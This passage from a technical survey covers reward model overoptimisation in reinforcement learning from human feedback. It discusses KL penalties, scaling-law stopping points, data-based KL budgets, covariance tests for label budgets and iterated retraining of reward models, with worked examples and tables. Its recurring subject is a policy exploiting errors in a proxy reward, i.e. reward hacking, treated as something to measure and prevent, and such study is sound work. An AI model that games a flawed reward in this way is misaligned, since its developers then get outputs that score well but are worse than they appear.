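
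Half a nat is very little movement, and if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the true reward rises indefinitely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can be too cautious when the set of possible rewards is too broad. One remedy they propose is to consider only rewards that combine known features, such as speed and commuting time in a traffic simulation. This is difficult for open-ended text, and they didn't do it in their language-model experiment. Their method optimises the worst-case reward, so it unsurprisingly did better on that measure than the χ² method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and it remained competitive on the true reward.

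### The dispute over KL penalties

The main objection to all these penalties is that they do not correct the faulty reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call KL control "a last-resort hedge". KL control reduces the damage by limiting how far the policy moves, but the policy still maximises the wrong objective within that limit. They also cite earlier work for the argument that a KL penalty can exclude good policies far from π_0.

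The anchored recursion supports the first part of this objection, since its endpoint lies on the path that unanchored training follows. It also shows how large the second drawback can be. Suppose an exact checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the starting model is right once in a million tries. An anchor of strength β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, the model ends up correct 2.2% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 99.8% of the time. Training without an anchor is best in this case because the checker has no errors to exploit.

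This is the strongest argument for omitting the KL penalty, a practice that Wang and colleagues describe in recent work on reasoning. They cite one project that trained with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Another removed the penalty when training on long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that moving far from the starting model is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

But a rule-based reward can be incomplete. The text-recognition score comes from a program rather than a model trained to predict human preference, but it measures only the lettering, so training on it could ruin the rest of the picture. Checking a final answer likewise doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable. Whether a developer can drop the penalty therefore depends on how much of the desired quality the rule covers.

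Wang and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. They suppose that the true scores for a prompt differ from the proxy scores by at most δ in total, and minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true scores. In the exact solution, every response except the top-scoring one gets probability (r̂ − t)/δ if its proxy score r̂ is above some threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability.

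This solution doesn't depend on π_0, so a response doesn't get less probability for being rare to begin with. If the three kinds of response in the running example are single responses, the exploit always gets the most probability. For any δ of at least 1, the true reward is −1/δ, which is below the starting policy's 0.1. The practical algorithm does depend on π_0. It starts there, takes gradient steps with a bonus added to the reward, and increases δ as the KL divergence from π_0 grows, so that divergence serves as a measure of how little to trust the reward.

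In their experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on a proxy that agreed with a larger reward model in 85.7% of comparisons. The peak gain in the larger model's score, averaged over five runs, was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. Averaging several reward models gave 0.94, and optimising for the worst-case reward rather than the worst-case regret gave 0.79. A developer could find these peaks only by measuring the true reward during training.

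The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because none of the runs used an explicit KL penalty as a comparison. Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward model to set δ and tune the method. Their correction raised the peak, but they report that all methods can deteriorate after moving too far from the starting model, so the total tilt still needs a limit.

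## How to decide when to stop

The proxy reward keeps rising past the turning point, so a stopping rule needs another source of information about the true reward. Developers can use earlier runs, the amount of data behind the reward model, true scores on a sample of responses, an assumed limit on the proxy's error, or checks made while the loop runs. Several stopping rules limit the KL divergence from π_0 rather than the number of rounds. From here on, K is this limit in nats, no longer a number of samples.

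### Fitting a curve to earlier runs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward when measuring overoptimisation. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies, most of them with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty.

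Let d be the square root of KL(π ‖ π_0). The gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, unrelated to the averaging rate and anchor strength in earlier sections. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

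Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping point. For best-of-N it is d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning it is d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β exp(α/β − 1). Missing the peak on the low side costs less than missing it on the high side:

| KL as a multiple of the best KL | Share of peak gain, best-of-N | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
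| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

When the variance in a tilting loop stays steady, d grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so running twice as many rounds as planned leads to the case in the last row.

The coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A developer who has fitted the curve for a few small reward models could therefore predict the peak for a larger one.

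In a separate test, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty toward the starting model. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the true reward, so its effect was much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues later improved the true reward at a given KL with reference resets, so the trade-off between KL and true reward depends on the training method.

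The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that learn directly from comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods. They used win rates against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4, in place of the true reward. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. Curves that are indistinguishable near the peak can differ greatly beyond it, as the last row of the table shows.

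In many of their weakly constrained runs, the win rate peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the model's implied rewards predicted the win rate well, so a stopping rule based on these usual training statistics would have missed the peak.

Fitting a curve requires measuring the true reward in earlier runs, preferably past the peak. The estimated peak can also be sensitive to small errors. If α/β is 3, the reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at 55 nats, but an estimate of 3.3 would put it at 99. A KL budget also doesn't transfer between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N both to improve the model and to overoptimise it. A curve fitted to old runs contains no information about an exploit that none of those runs found.

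### A budget set by the amount of data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise for longer, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much longer. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes letting the KL budget grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Their model treats post-training as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_r. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool admissible. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs from the pool, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the starting policy also chooses without knowledge of the rewards. Whatever reward model or training method the developer uses,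 the gain in true reward is then at most

σ_r √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two parts, one for each quantity in the minimum.

The first part uses the KL budget and gives Mroueh's bound, applied to the true reward. Let Δ be the gain and let t be any positive number. The derivation of the exponential tilt showed that no policy's average reward, minus its KL divergence from the start, can exceed the logarithm of the normaliser. Apply this to the reward t(r* − μ). Under the starting policy the true reward is normally distributed, so the logarithm is t²σ_r²/2, and

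tΔ ≤ K + t²σ_r²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ_r gives Δ ≤ σ_r√(2K).

The second part uses the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses from one another, so choosing any of them gives an expected reward of μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest value of r* − μ among the admissible responses in the dataset, or zero if that is larger. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(r* − μ)) over those responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ_r²/2). Taking logarithms gives

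t E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ_r²/2,

and the best choice of t gives the second limit.

Once the budget K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further doesn't raise the ceiling. Doubling the data raises this threshold by about log 2, or 0.7 nats. If the budget was 8 nats before the doubling, the ceiling rises from 4.00 to 4.17 standard deviations of the true reward.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the upper limit. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their ranking, and then select the best admissible one that the budget allows. This reaches a reward of about σ_r√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both terms in the minimum are large. For very large datasets, the upper limit and this construction determine the achievable reward to within a factor of √2, but the useful budget only to within a factor of 2. The gap is wider at realistic sizes.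 With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the upper limit stops rising at a budget of 8.7 nats, while the reward from the construction stops rising at 2.0 nats.

The theorem also doesn't predict a turning point, because the ceiling levels off as K grows but never falls. Aouad and colleagues' construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. With such a proxy, the average true reward equals the average proxy reward for every policy, so overoptimisation can't occur. The advice not to exceed log(pM) therefore also depends on the observation that real reward models do worse than this proxy.

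The experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N or an exponential tilt, and recorded the highest true reward over all strengths. They then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to these peaks.

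With exact labels, the line explained 97 to 99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes and both methods. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the exact ones, it explained 95 to 96% for the two smaller proxies. A line in √M did much worse, explaining 80% for the smallest proxy with exact labels. A line in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0% compared with 99.2%, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. These results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root.

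These fits describe the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, which is the main gap for a stopping rule. The experiments also reweight fixed samples instead of training a policy. Developers can't measure p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and a tenfold error in p shifts the budget by 2.3 nats. The rule is probably most useful for adjusting a budget that already works. For example, it gives a developer who doubles the dataset grounds to add 0.7 nats, but it doesn't justify choosing 8 nats in the first place.

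### Turning a KL budget into rounds

For a tilting loop, the approximation KL ≈ η²T²σ²/2 gives

ηT ≈ √(2K)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores under π_0. For repeated best-of-N, KL ≈ T log N − 1, so

T ≈ (K + 1)/log N.

Rounding down gives the number of rounds that each budget allows:

| Budget K (nats) | Tilting, ησ = 0.1 | Tilting, ησ = 0.5 | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
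|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 40 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 44 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Raising the budget from 2 to 8 nats allows twice as many tilting rounds but three times as many best-of-2 rounds. Doubling the dataset adds 0.7 nats to the budget, which allows one more round of best-of-2, or about 4% more total tilt if the budget was already 8 nats. An anchor of strength β can enforce the same limit. The total tilt then ends at 1/β, so a budget of K nats requires β = σ/√(2K), which is 0.25 for K = 8 and σ = 1.

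The tilting formula can fail badly when a rare group of responses scores far above the rest, so it is safer to plan with the formula and then measure the KL divergence K. Averaging log[π_t(y)/π_0(y)] over responses drawn from π_t estimates K, using probabilities from both models but no labels. If scores are normally distributed, this log-ratio has a standard deviation of √(2K), so 400 responses are enough to estimate a divergence of 8 nats to within about 0.2 nats.

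Even an accurately measured budget is an average over prompts, so the policy can move very far on a few prompts without the average showing it. The right value also depends on the model and the reward model.

### Calibrating on true scores

A developer who can get some true scores, either from experts or from a model that requires too much compute to use in training, can estimate the turning point directly. HedgeTune, a tuning method from Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-N.

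1. Draw responses from the starting model and obtain both the proxy score and the true score of each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. For a candidate N, estimate the slope of the average true reward by averaging r*(u) × (1/N + log u) × N u^(N−1) over the sample.
4. Find the N at which this slope is zero, using a standard root-finding method, and round it to a whole number.

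The factor 1/N + log u is the derivative, with respect to N, of the logarithm of the best-of-N density, N u^(N−1). The developer can use the same sample for every candidate N, so they need to collect the true scores only once.

One of Khalaf and colleagues' test cases has an exact solution. The true reward of a response with rank u is proportional to u^12 (1 − u), so it rises until a rank of about 0.92 and then falls to zero at rank 1. The average true reward under best-of-N is proportional to N/[(N + 12)(N + 13)], which peaks at N = √156, or about 12.5. HedgeTune found this peak. A loop that repeats best-of-2 doubles the equivalent N every round, so it reaches 95% of the maximum average true reward after three rounds, 98% after four and 81% after five. It should therefore stop after the fourth round.

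For an exponential tilt, the slope is the covariance derived earlier. We can estimate it by weighting each sampled response in proportion to exp(λ r̂) and computing the weighted covariance of the two scores, then increase λ until that covariance reaches zero. A training round that reweights a small batch is what Khalaf and colleagues call soft best-of-N. Its derivative with respect to η is the average covariance within a batch, so labelled batches could show whether a planned step is too large. But they report that estimates for this method can be numerically unstable.

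Best-of-Poisson is a way to try out a tilt without training. It draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the exact tilt with the same average proxy reward. A developer could collect true scores for the responses it keeps before starting a training run.

In a larger test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy misleading at the top of its range. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned strength beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% in true reward from around N = 50. They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Exploitation was more apparent for proxies trained on less data or on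 labels with 25% noise. Sometimes the true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was to leave the model unchanged. In other runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose.

That last pattern is a problem for step 4, which assumes that the slope crosses zero only once. The theorem behind this assumption does not hold in general, so plotting the estimated true reward over the whole range is better than accepting the first root.

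Calibration on the starting model also misses exploits too rare to appear in the sample. Repeating the calibration every few rounds on responses from the current model would reduce this risk but would require more labels.

### Stopping for the worst case

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires a limit on how much the proxy and true rewards can disagree, but no true scores. It studies tasks with finitely many states and actions, and describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a single prompt, this is the list of response probabilities. The average reward is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the list of rewards, so the question of when to stop can be treated geometrically.

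Centre the proxy rewards so that they sum to zero, and let ‖r̂‖ be the length of the resulting vector. Suppose the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors is at most θ, where θ is below 90°. A training step moves the policy in some direction, at an angle φ to the proxy vector, where

cos φ = (gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved × ‖r̂‖).

The worst possible true reward is at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step lowers it if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. So the rule is to stop before the first step for which

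(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖r̂‖.

Until the stopping point, no true reward within the angle θ can fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of distance only decreases during training, the stopping rule also picks the policy along the path that does best in the worst case.

Tests of the rule used small simulated tasks, including grid worlds, random transition tables and trees, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall when given the correct angle. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the allowed angle could fall, even if most such rewards would still rise. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.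 If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

The three-response example shows a further difficulty for language models. Early tilting mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones, and late tilting replaces good responses with exploits. If we treat each kind of response as a single response, both replacements gain 1 point of proxy reward over the same distance, or 0.71 per unit of distance, so any threshold that permits the useful steps also permits the harmful ones. The angle between the two rewards is 120°, so no correct limit on it is below 90°. A developer who knew this would not start tilting, and would give up the entire rise in true reward from 0.10 to 0.78.

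The angle is a poor measure here because it counts every possible response equally, however unlikely the starting model is to produce it. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, so the angle would mostly reflect how the reward model scores nonsense. The rule is better suited to small, well-specified tasks where a fall in true reward would be very harmful.

### Watching for a fall during the run

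The remaining option is to keep testing the model during training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run when its score on an independent evaluation falls k times in a row, and keeping the best saved model. The paper tests this rule in a simulation of a computing cluster, where 60% of the reinforcement learning runs eventually overoptimised and the others kept improving. With k = 2, the rule caught 99% of the bad runs and stopped 1.5% of the good ones. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38% and wrongly stopped 25%. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, but testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

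The simulation used artificial curves with a clear rise or fall, which makes a decline easier to detect. Near a peak the true reward is almost flat, and noise determines whether the measured score goes up or down. If the true reward doesn't change and the errors are independent, three successive measurements have a 1 in 6 chance of showing two falls in a row. Over ten measurements, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Requiring three falls in a row reduces it to 23% but delays the response to a real decline. A false alarm on a flat stretch does little harm unless the true reward would have risen again later.

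Some monitoring methods try to avoid using true labels. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They report that exploits lie far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation, across four language models and 15 datasets. They flag a response if fewer than 1% of the starting model's responses would be expected to lie that far out, and use the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop.

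Flagging unusual responses can also catch ones that are much better than anything the starting model normally writes, and it would miss exploits that look ordinary. The right threshold is unclear too. Exploits make up 5.2% of responses at the turning point in the three-response example, but a larger share would be tolerable if good responses were worth more. Like the gradient norm, the flagged share is more useful for deciding when to collect true labels than for deciding when to stop.

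### How many labels a round needs

Suppose labellers compare responses from the new model with responses from the best model so far. The developer needs about 1.55/δ² comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model's win rate is only 0.5 − δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good. Detecting a win rate of 45% takes about 620 comparisons, and detecting one of 48% takes about 3,900. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall of 0.1 in true reward lowers the win rate by at most about 2.5 percentage points, so detecting it takes at least about 2,500 comparisons.

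When labellers give absolute scores instead, each model needs about 6.2 × (s_1² + s_2²)/D² labels, where D is the fall in true reward and s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations of the true reward under the two models. Near the peak, D is so small that this number becomes impractical. A test based on the slope formula should need fewer labels. The developer labels responses from the current model only and checks whether the covariance between their true and proxy scores is negative. This takes about 6.2 × v/C² labels, where C is the covariance and v is the variance of the product of the two scores' deviations from their means.

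In the three-response example with η = 0.5, the best model is the one after eight rounds, with a true reward of 0.775. The two tests compare as follows:

| Round | Total tilt λ | Fall from round 8 | Labels per model to detect the fall | Labels to detect a negative covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 33,000 | 370 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.071 | 880 | 60 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.186 | 160 | 20 |

The smallest figures are rough, because the approximation behind them works poorly for so few labels. Still, the covariance test needs far fewer labels in every row, because it shows the direction of the next small step, while comparing averages works only once the damage has accumulated. With 200 labels per model, comparing averages would probably not detect the decline until round 11, and the covariance test would probably detect it at round 10.

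The covariance has to be computed within each prompt, so each prompt needs at least two labelled responses. Pairwise preference labels also work. For two responses drawn from the current model, the gap between their proxy scores counts as positive if the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response and negative otherwise. When differences in quality are small, the average of these signed gaps is approximately the covariance. The test assumes that the next update is close to an exact tilt, and it cannot show whether a step is large enough to jump past the turning point.

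If the developer saves every model, late detection wastes compute but does no lasting harm. However, choosing the saved model with the highest measured score repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because measurement error partly determines which model scores highest. Among ten equally good models, the highest measurement exceeds the true score by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With 200 labels per model and a standard deviation of 0.55, that is an overestimate of about 0.06, so the developer should score the chosen model again on fresh labels before reporting how good it is.

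## Rewards that change between rounds

A developer can label the latest responses and train a new reward model on them instead of stopping at the turning point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as normal practice for developers to keep updating both the preference data and the reward model.

Write r̂_t for the reward model in round t. Unrolling the recursion as before gives

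π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(η Σ_t r̂_t(y)) = π_0(y) exp(λ r̄(y)),

where r̄ is the average of the T reward models. The exact final policy is the same as after a single tilt by this average, whatever order the reward models came in. The regret bound for changing rewards covers this case too, but it still concerns only the proxy rewards.

### How errors cancel

If each round's reward model makes different errors, they partly cancel in r̄. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with variance σ_e², are independent of the true reward, and have correlation ρ between any two reward models. The error of the average then has variance σ_e² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/T], and the real share of the gain is

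σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/T]).

With σ_r = σ_e, using four reward models with independent errors raises this share from 50% to 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to only 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. Reward models that start from the same network and share training data probably have strongly correlated errors.

Cancellation can also stop an exploit. In the three-response example, the flawed reward model gives the exploit a score of 2 instead of −1. If one round in four uses that model and the rest use correct scores, the exploit's average score is −0.25, below the good response's 1. The exploit wins in the long run only if more than two-thirds of the rounds have this error.

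### Reversing an earlier tilt

The sum gives an old, faulty reward model as much weight as a new one. Later rounds can cancel an earlier tilt only by adding an equally large tilt in the opposite direction. If a new reward model scores the exploit and the good response equally, the exploit keeps its lead.

Suppose the flawed reward model in the example runs for 20 rounds at η = 1, and a perfect one then replaces it. By then, only about two responses in a million are good. The perfect model scores them 2 points above the exploit, so exact tilting would make the two equally common after a further total tilt of 6.5. But a batch of 16,000 responses has a 97% chance of containing no good response. Every response in such a batch is an exploit with the same score, so training has no difference to learn from. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also points out that,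 in online training generally, a policy that gives the best response a small probability may never sample it.

Restarting from π_0 avoids the problem because one in ten of its responses is good, but it also discards any useful tilt from earlier rounds. A developer who has saved the old reward models can restore that tilt by restarting with their average, though this also restores their errors.

An anchor penalty gradually reduces the influence of old rewards, at the same rate for good and bad ones. With an anchor of strength β, the newest reward enters the exponent with weight η/(1 + ηβ), and every later round divides that weight by 1 + ηβ again. At η = 1 and β = 0.24, the influence of an old reward model halves about every three rounds.

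### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these options on instructions from AlpacaFarm. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model labelled them, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, or 0.02 points for a policy 200 nats from its starting point. The number of training steps, rather than the penalty, limited each round, which made overoptimisation easy to observe. Most configurations ran with eight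 random seeds.

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. Each round restarted from π_0, and by the fourth, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration, and the distributions of proxy and true scores still drifted apart at high KL.

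Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Training the proxy on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on a mixed sample of constant size, worked less well. In the runs with only the latest data, the fourth proxy trained on as many comparisons as the first, and the policy again started from π_0, yet the collapse did not recur. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even when their number stayed the same, though this configuration had only four seeds. The further advantage of pooling may come simply from having four times as much data.

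Combining the reward models worked less well than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, taking the average or the lowest score came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. The smaller proxies may share too many errors for averaging to remove, although Wolf and colleagues did not measure how correlated the errors were.

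Recovery depended most on the starting policy. Restarting each round from π_0 was the most robust option. When training continued from the last policy, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which after so much training left the policy's responses too similar for further optimisation. This matches the sampling argument above. Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger proxy, but the worst runs still did not recover.

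These results are consistent with the success of reference resets on summaries. A reset keeps the policy where it is, and it helped in runs where the policy was still in a good region. In the AlpacaFarm runs, the policy had already left that region when the next round began.

### Whether retraining settles down

Ideally, the cycle would reach a stable reward model, one that does not change when retrained on responses from a policy optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if the policy's responses change only slightly when the reward model changes slightly.

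Strong tilting violates the last condition. At a total tilt of 20, changing the gap between two responses' scores by 0.1 changes their relative odds by a factor of 7.4. A small correction to the reward model can therefore shift the policy to new responses, where the reward model has other errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this interaction as a game between policy and reward model, and proposes penalising the policy according to how sensitive the reward model is to retraining.

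A stable reward model can also be wrong. If it scores an excellent response too low, the policy stops producing that response, so the response gets no new labels that could correct the score.

One remedy is to keep older behaviour in the comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. In each round, labellers compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and the correction is trained on all comparisons so far. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's.

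Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, if the reference were better, it would be preferred in the comparisons, the repaired reward would rank it higher, and the policy could not be optimal for that reward. The theorem assumes noise-free labels on every pair of possible behaviours and a correction that fits all of them. They tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and blood-glucose simulations from Pan and colleagues' work and on a small grid world, with labels simulated from the true reward. The method matched or beat every alternative in the final round and exceeded the reference policy in all four environments. Several alternatives oscillated or got worse as they received more labels. But in the glucose simulation, training longer against the repaired reward eventually lowered performance again.

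### What fresh labels add in theory

Labelling the latest policy's responses can be a large advantage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that draws pairs of responses from the current policy, gets preference labels and applies Direct Preference Optimization with π_0 as the reference. The loop's target is the fixed policy π_0(y) exp(r*(y)/β), renormalised, so the total tilt stays at 1/β no matter how many rounds it runs.

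The analysis assumes that:

- labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula for the true reward
- each policy is a tilt of π_0 by a weighted sum of d known features, and some choice of weights within a distance R of zero gives the target
- every combination of features varies somewhat under the target policy.

The coverage at distance r, written C(r), is the largest factor by which the variance of any combination of features under the target can exceed its variance under a policy whose weights are within r of the target's. It is at most exp(2r) and equals 1 at the target. A fourth assumption is that C(r), or an upper bound on it, grows regularly with r.

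One round with n comparisons takes a policy at distance r_k to a distance r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² ≤ a × C(r_k)/n,

and a depends on the number of features, the strength of the anchor and the confidence required. A better policy has better coverage, so its comparisons contain more information about the target, and the next policy is better still. For example, let C(r) = exp(2r), R = 3 and a/n = 0.005. The bound on the distance falls to 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 over four rounds. Drawing all four batches from π_0 would give 0.71.

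If each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to C(R), the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of about R/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a distance ε takes C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case if they all come from π_0. The loop needs only the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε). With C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the loop needs about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million.

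Rare responses are still a problem because they can make the batch-size threshold very large. The number of comparisons needed in the first round can grow exponentially with R, which is about 1/β when the rewards are bounded, so it can be exponential in 1/β, as in the earlier example from Nan and colleagues. Sampling from the latest policy speeds up learning only after the first batches have provided enough information for learning to begin.

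Nan and colleagues remove the exponential factor by also sampling from an explorer policy, chosen to produce responses on which the current policy could still be badly wrong given the data so far. An extra term keeps each new policy close to the last. They do not assume that preferences follow a reward, since people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats when each is given a KL penalty for moving away from π_0.

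The guarantee assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly every exact update, bounded ratios between the policies' probabilities, and symmetric preferences. Under these assumptions, the total shortfall over T rounds grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, with no factor exponential in 1/β, so the average per round shrinks like 1/√T. A second version reduces the total to order log T, but it assumes that harder optimisation problems can also be solved exactly. The first version needs batches that grow with the cube of the round number, so the experiments use a simpler approximation.

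In those experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, exploration made large steps safer. At the default step size, the win rate after three rounds was 45.8% with the standard method and 44.3% with the exploring method. With a step eight times larger, the standard method's win rate fell to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%, while the exploring method's rose to 47.9%. The runs with the larger step also used an anchor four times weaker, so the step size may not be the only cause of these changes.

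Kim and colleagues' theorem concerns r* because it assumes that the labels follow r*. If a fixed reward model or AI judge supplies the labels instead, the loop converges to that judge's preferences, including its errors, even when it labels fresh responses.

They also warn against replacing π_0 with the latest policy when the reward is fixed, because the tilts accumulate. In their test on the same Llama model, a method with a moving reference reached win rates of 40.8%, 43.0%, 43.8%, 43.6% and 42.9% over five rounds. Subtracting a multiple of log[π_t(y)/π_0(y)] from the reward as an anchor gave 39.0%, 42.2%, 42.7%, 43.9% and 44.1%. The decline without the anchor is small, and accumulation may not explain it. The KL weight was 10,000 times smaller in the first round than in the last, so in the exact theory the first round supplied 99% of the total tilt. The later rounds may have brought the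 model closer to a target that the first round had set but not reached.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

Some methods let the model supply its own reward, for example by judging its own responses. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability that the model gives to a response. With r̂_t(y) = log π_t(y), one round gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η log π_t(y)) = π_t(y)^(1+η).

If each round's reward is the current policy's log-probability, the policy after T rounds is proportional to π_0(y)^((1+η)^T). The exponent grows geometrically because each round makes the next reward steeper. If the reward stays fixed at log π_0(y), the exponent is only 1 + ηT.

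Suppose the model answers a question wrongly in one particular way 40% of the time, gives the correct answer 35% of the time, and divides the rest equally among 25 other wrong answers. With η = 0.5, exact tilting gives:

| Rounds | Exponent, updated reward | Correct | Exponent, frozen reward | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35.0% | 1 | 35.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 42.7% | 1.5 | 42.7% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 42.4% | 2 | 43.0% |
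| 5 | 7.6 | 26.6% | 3.5 | 38.5% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.05% | 6 | 31.0% |

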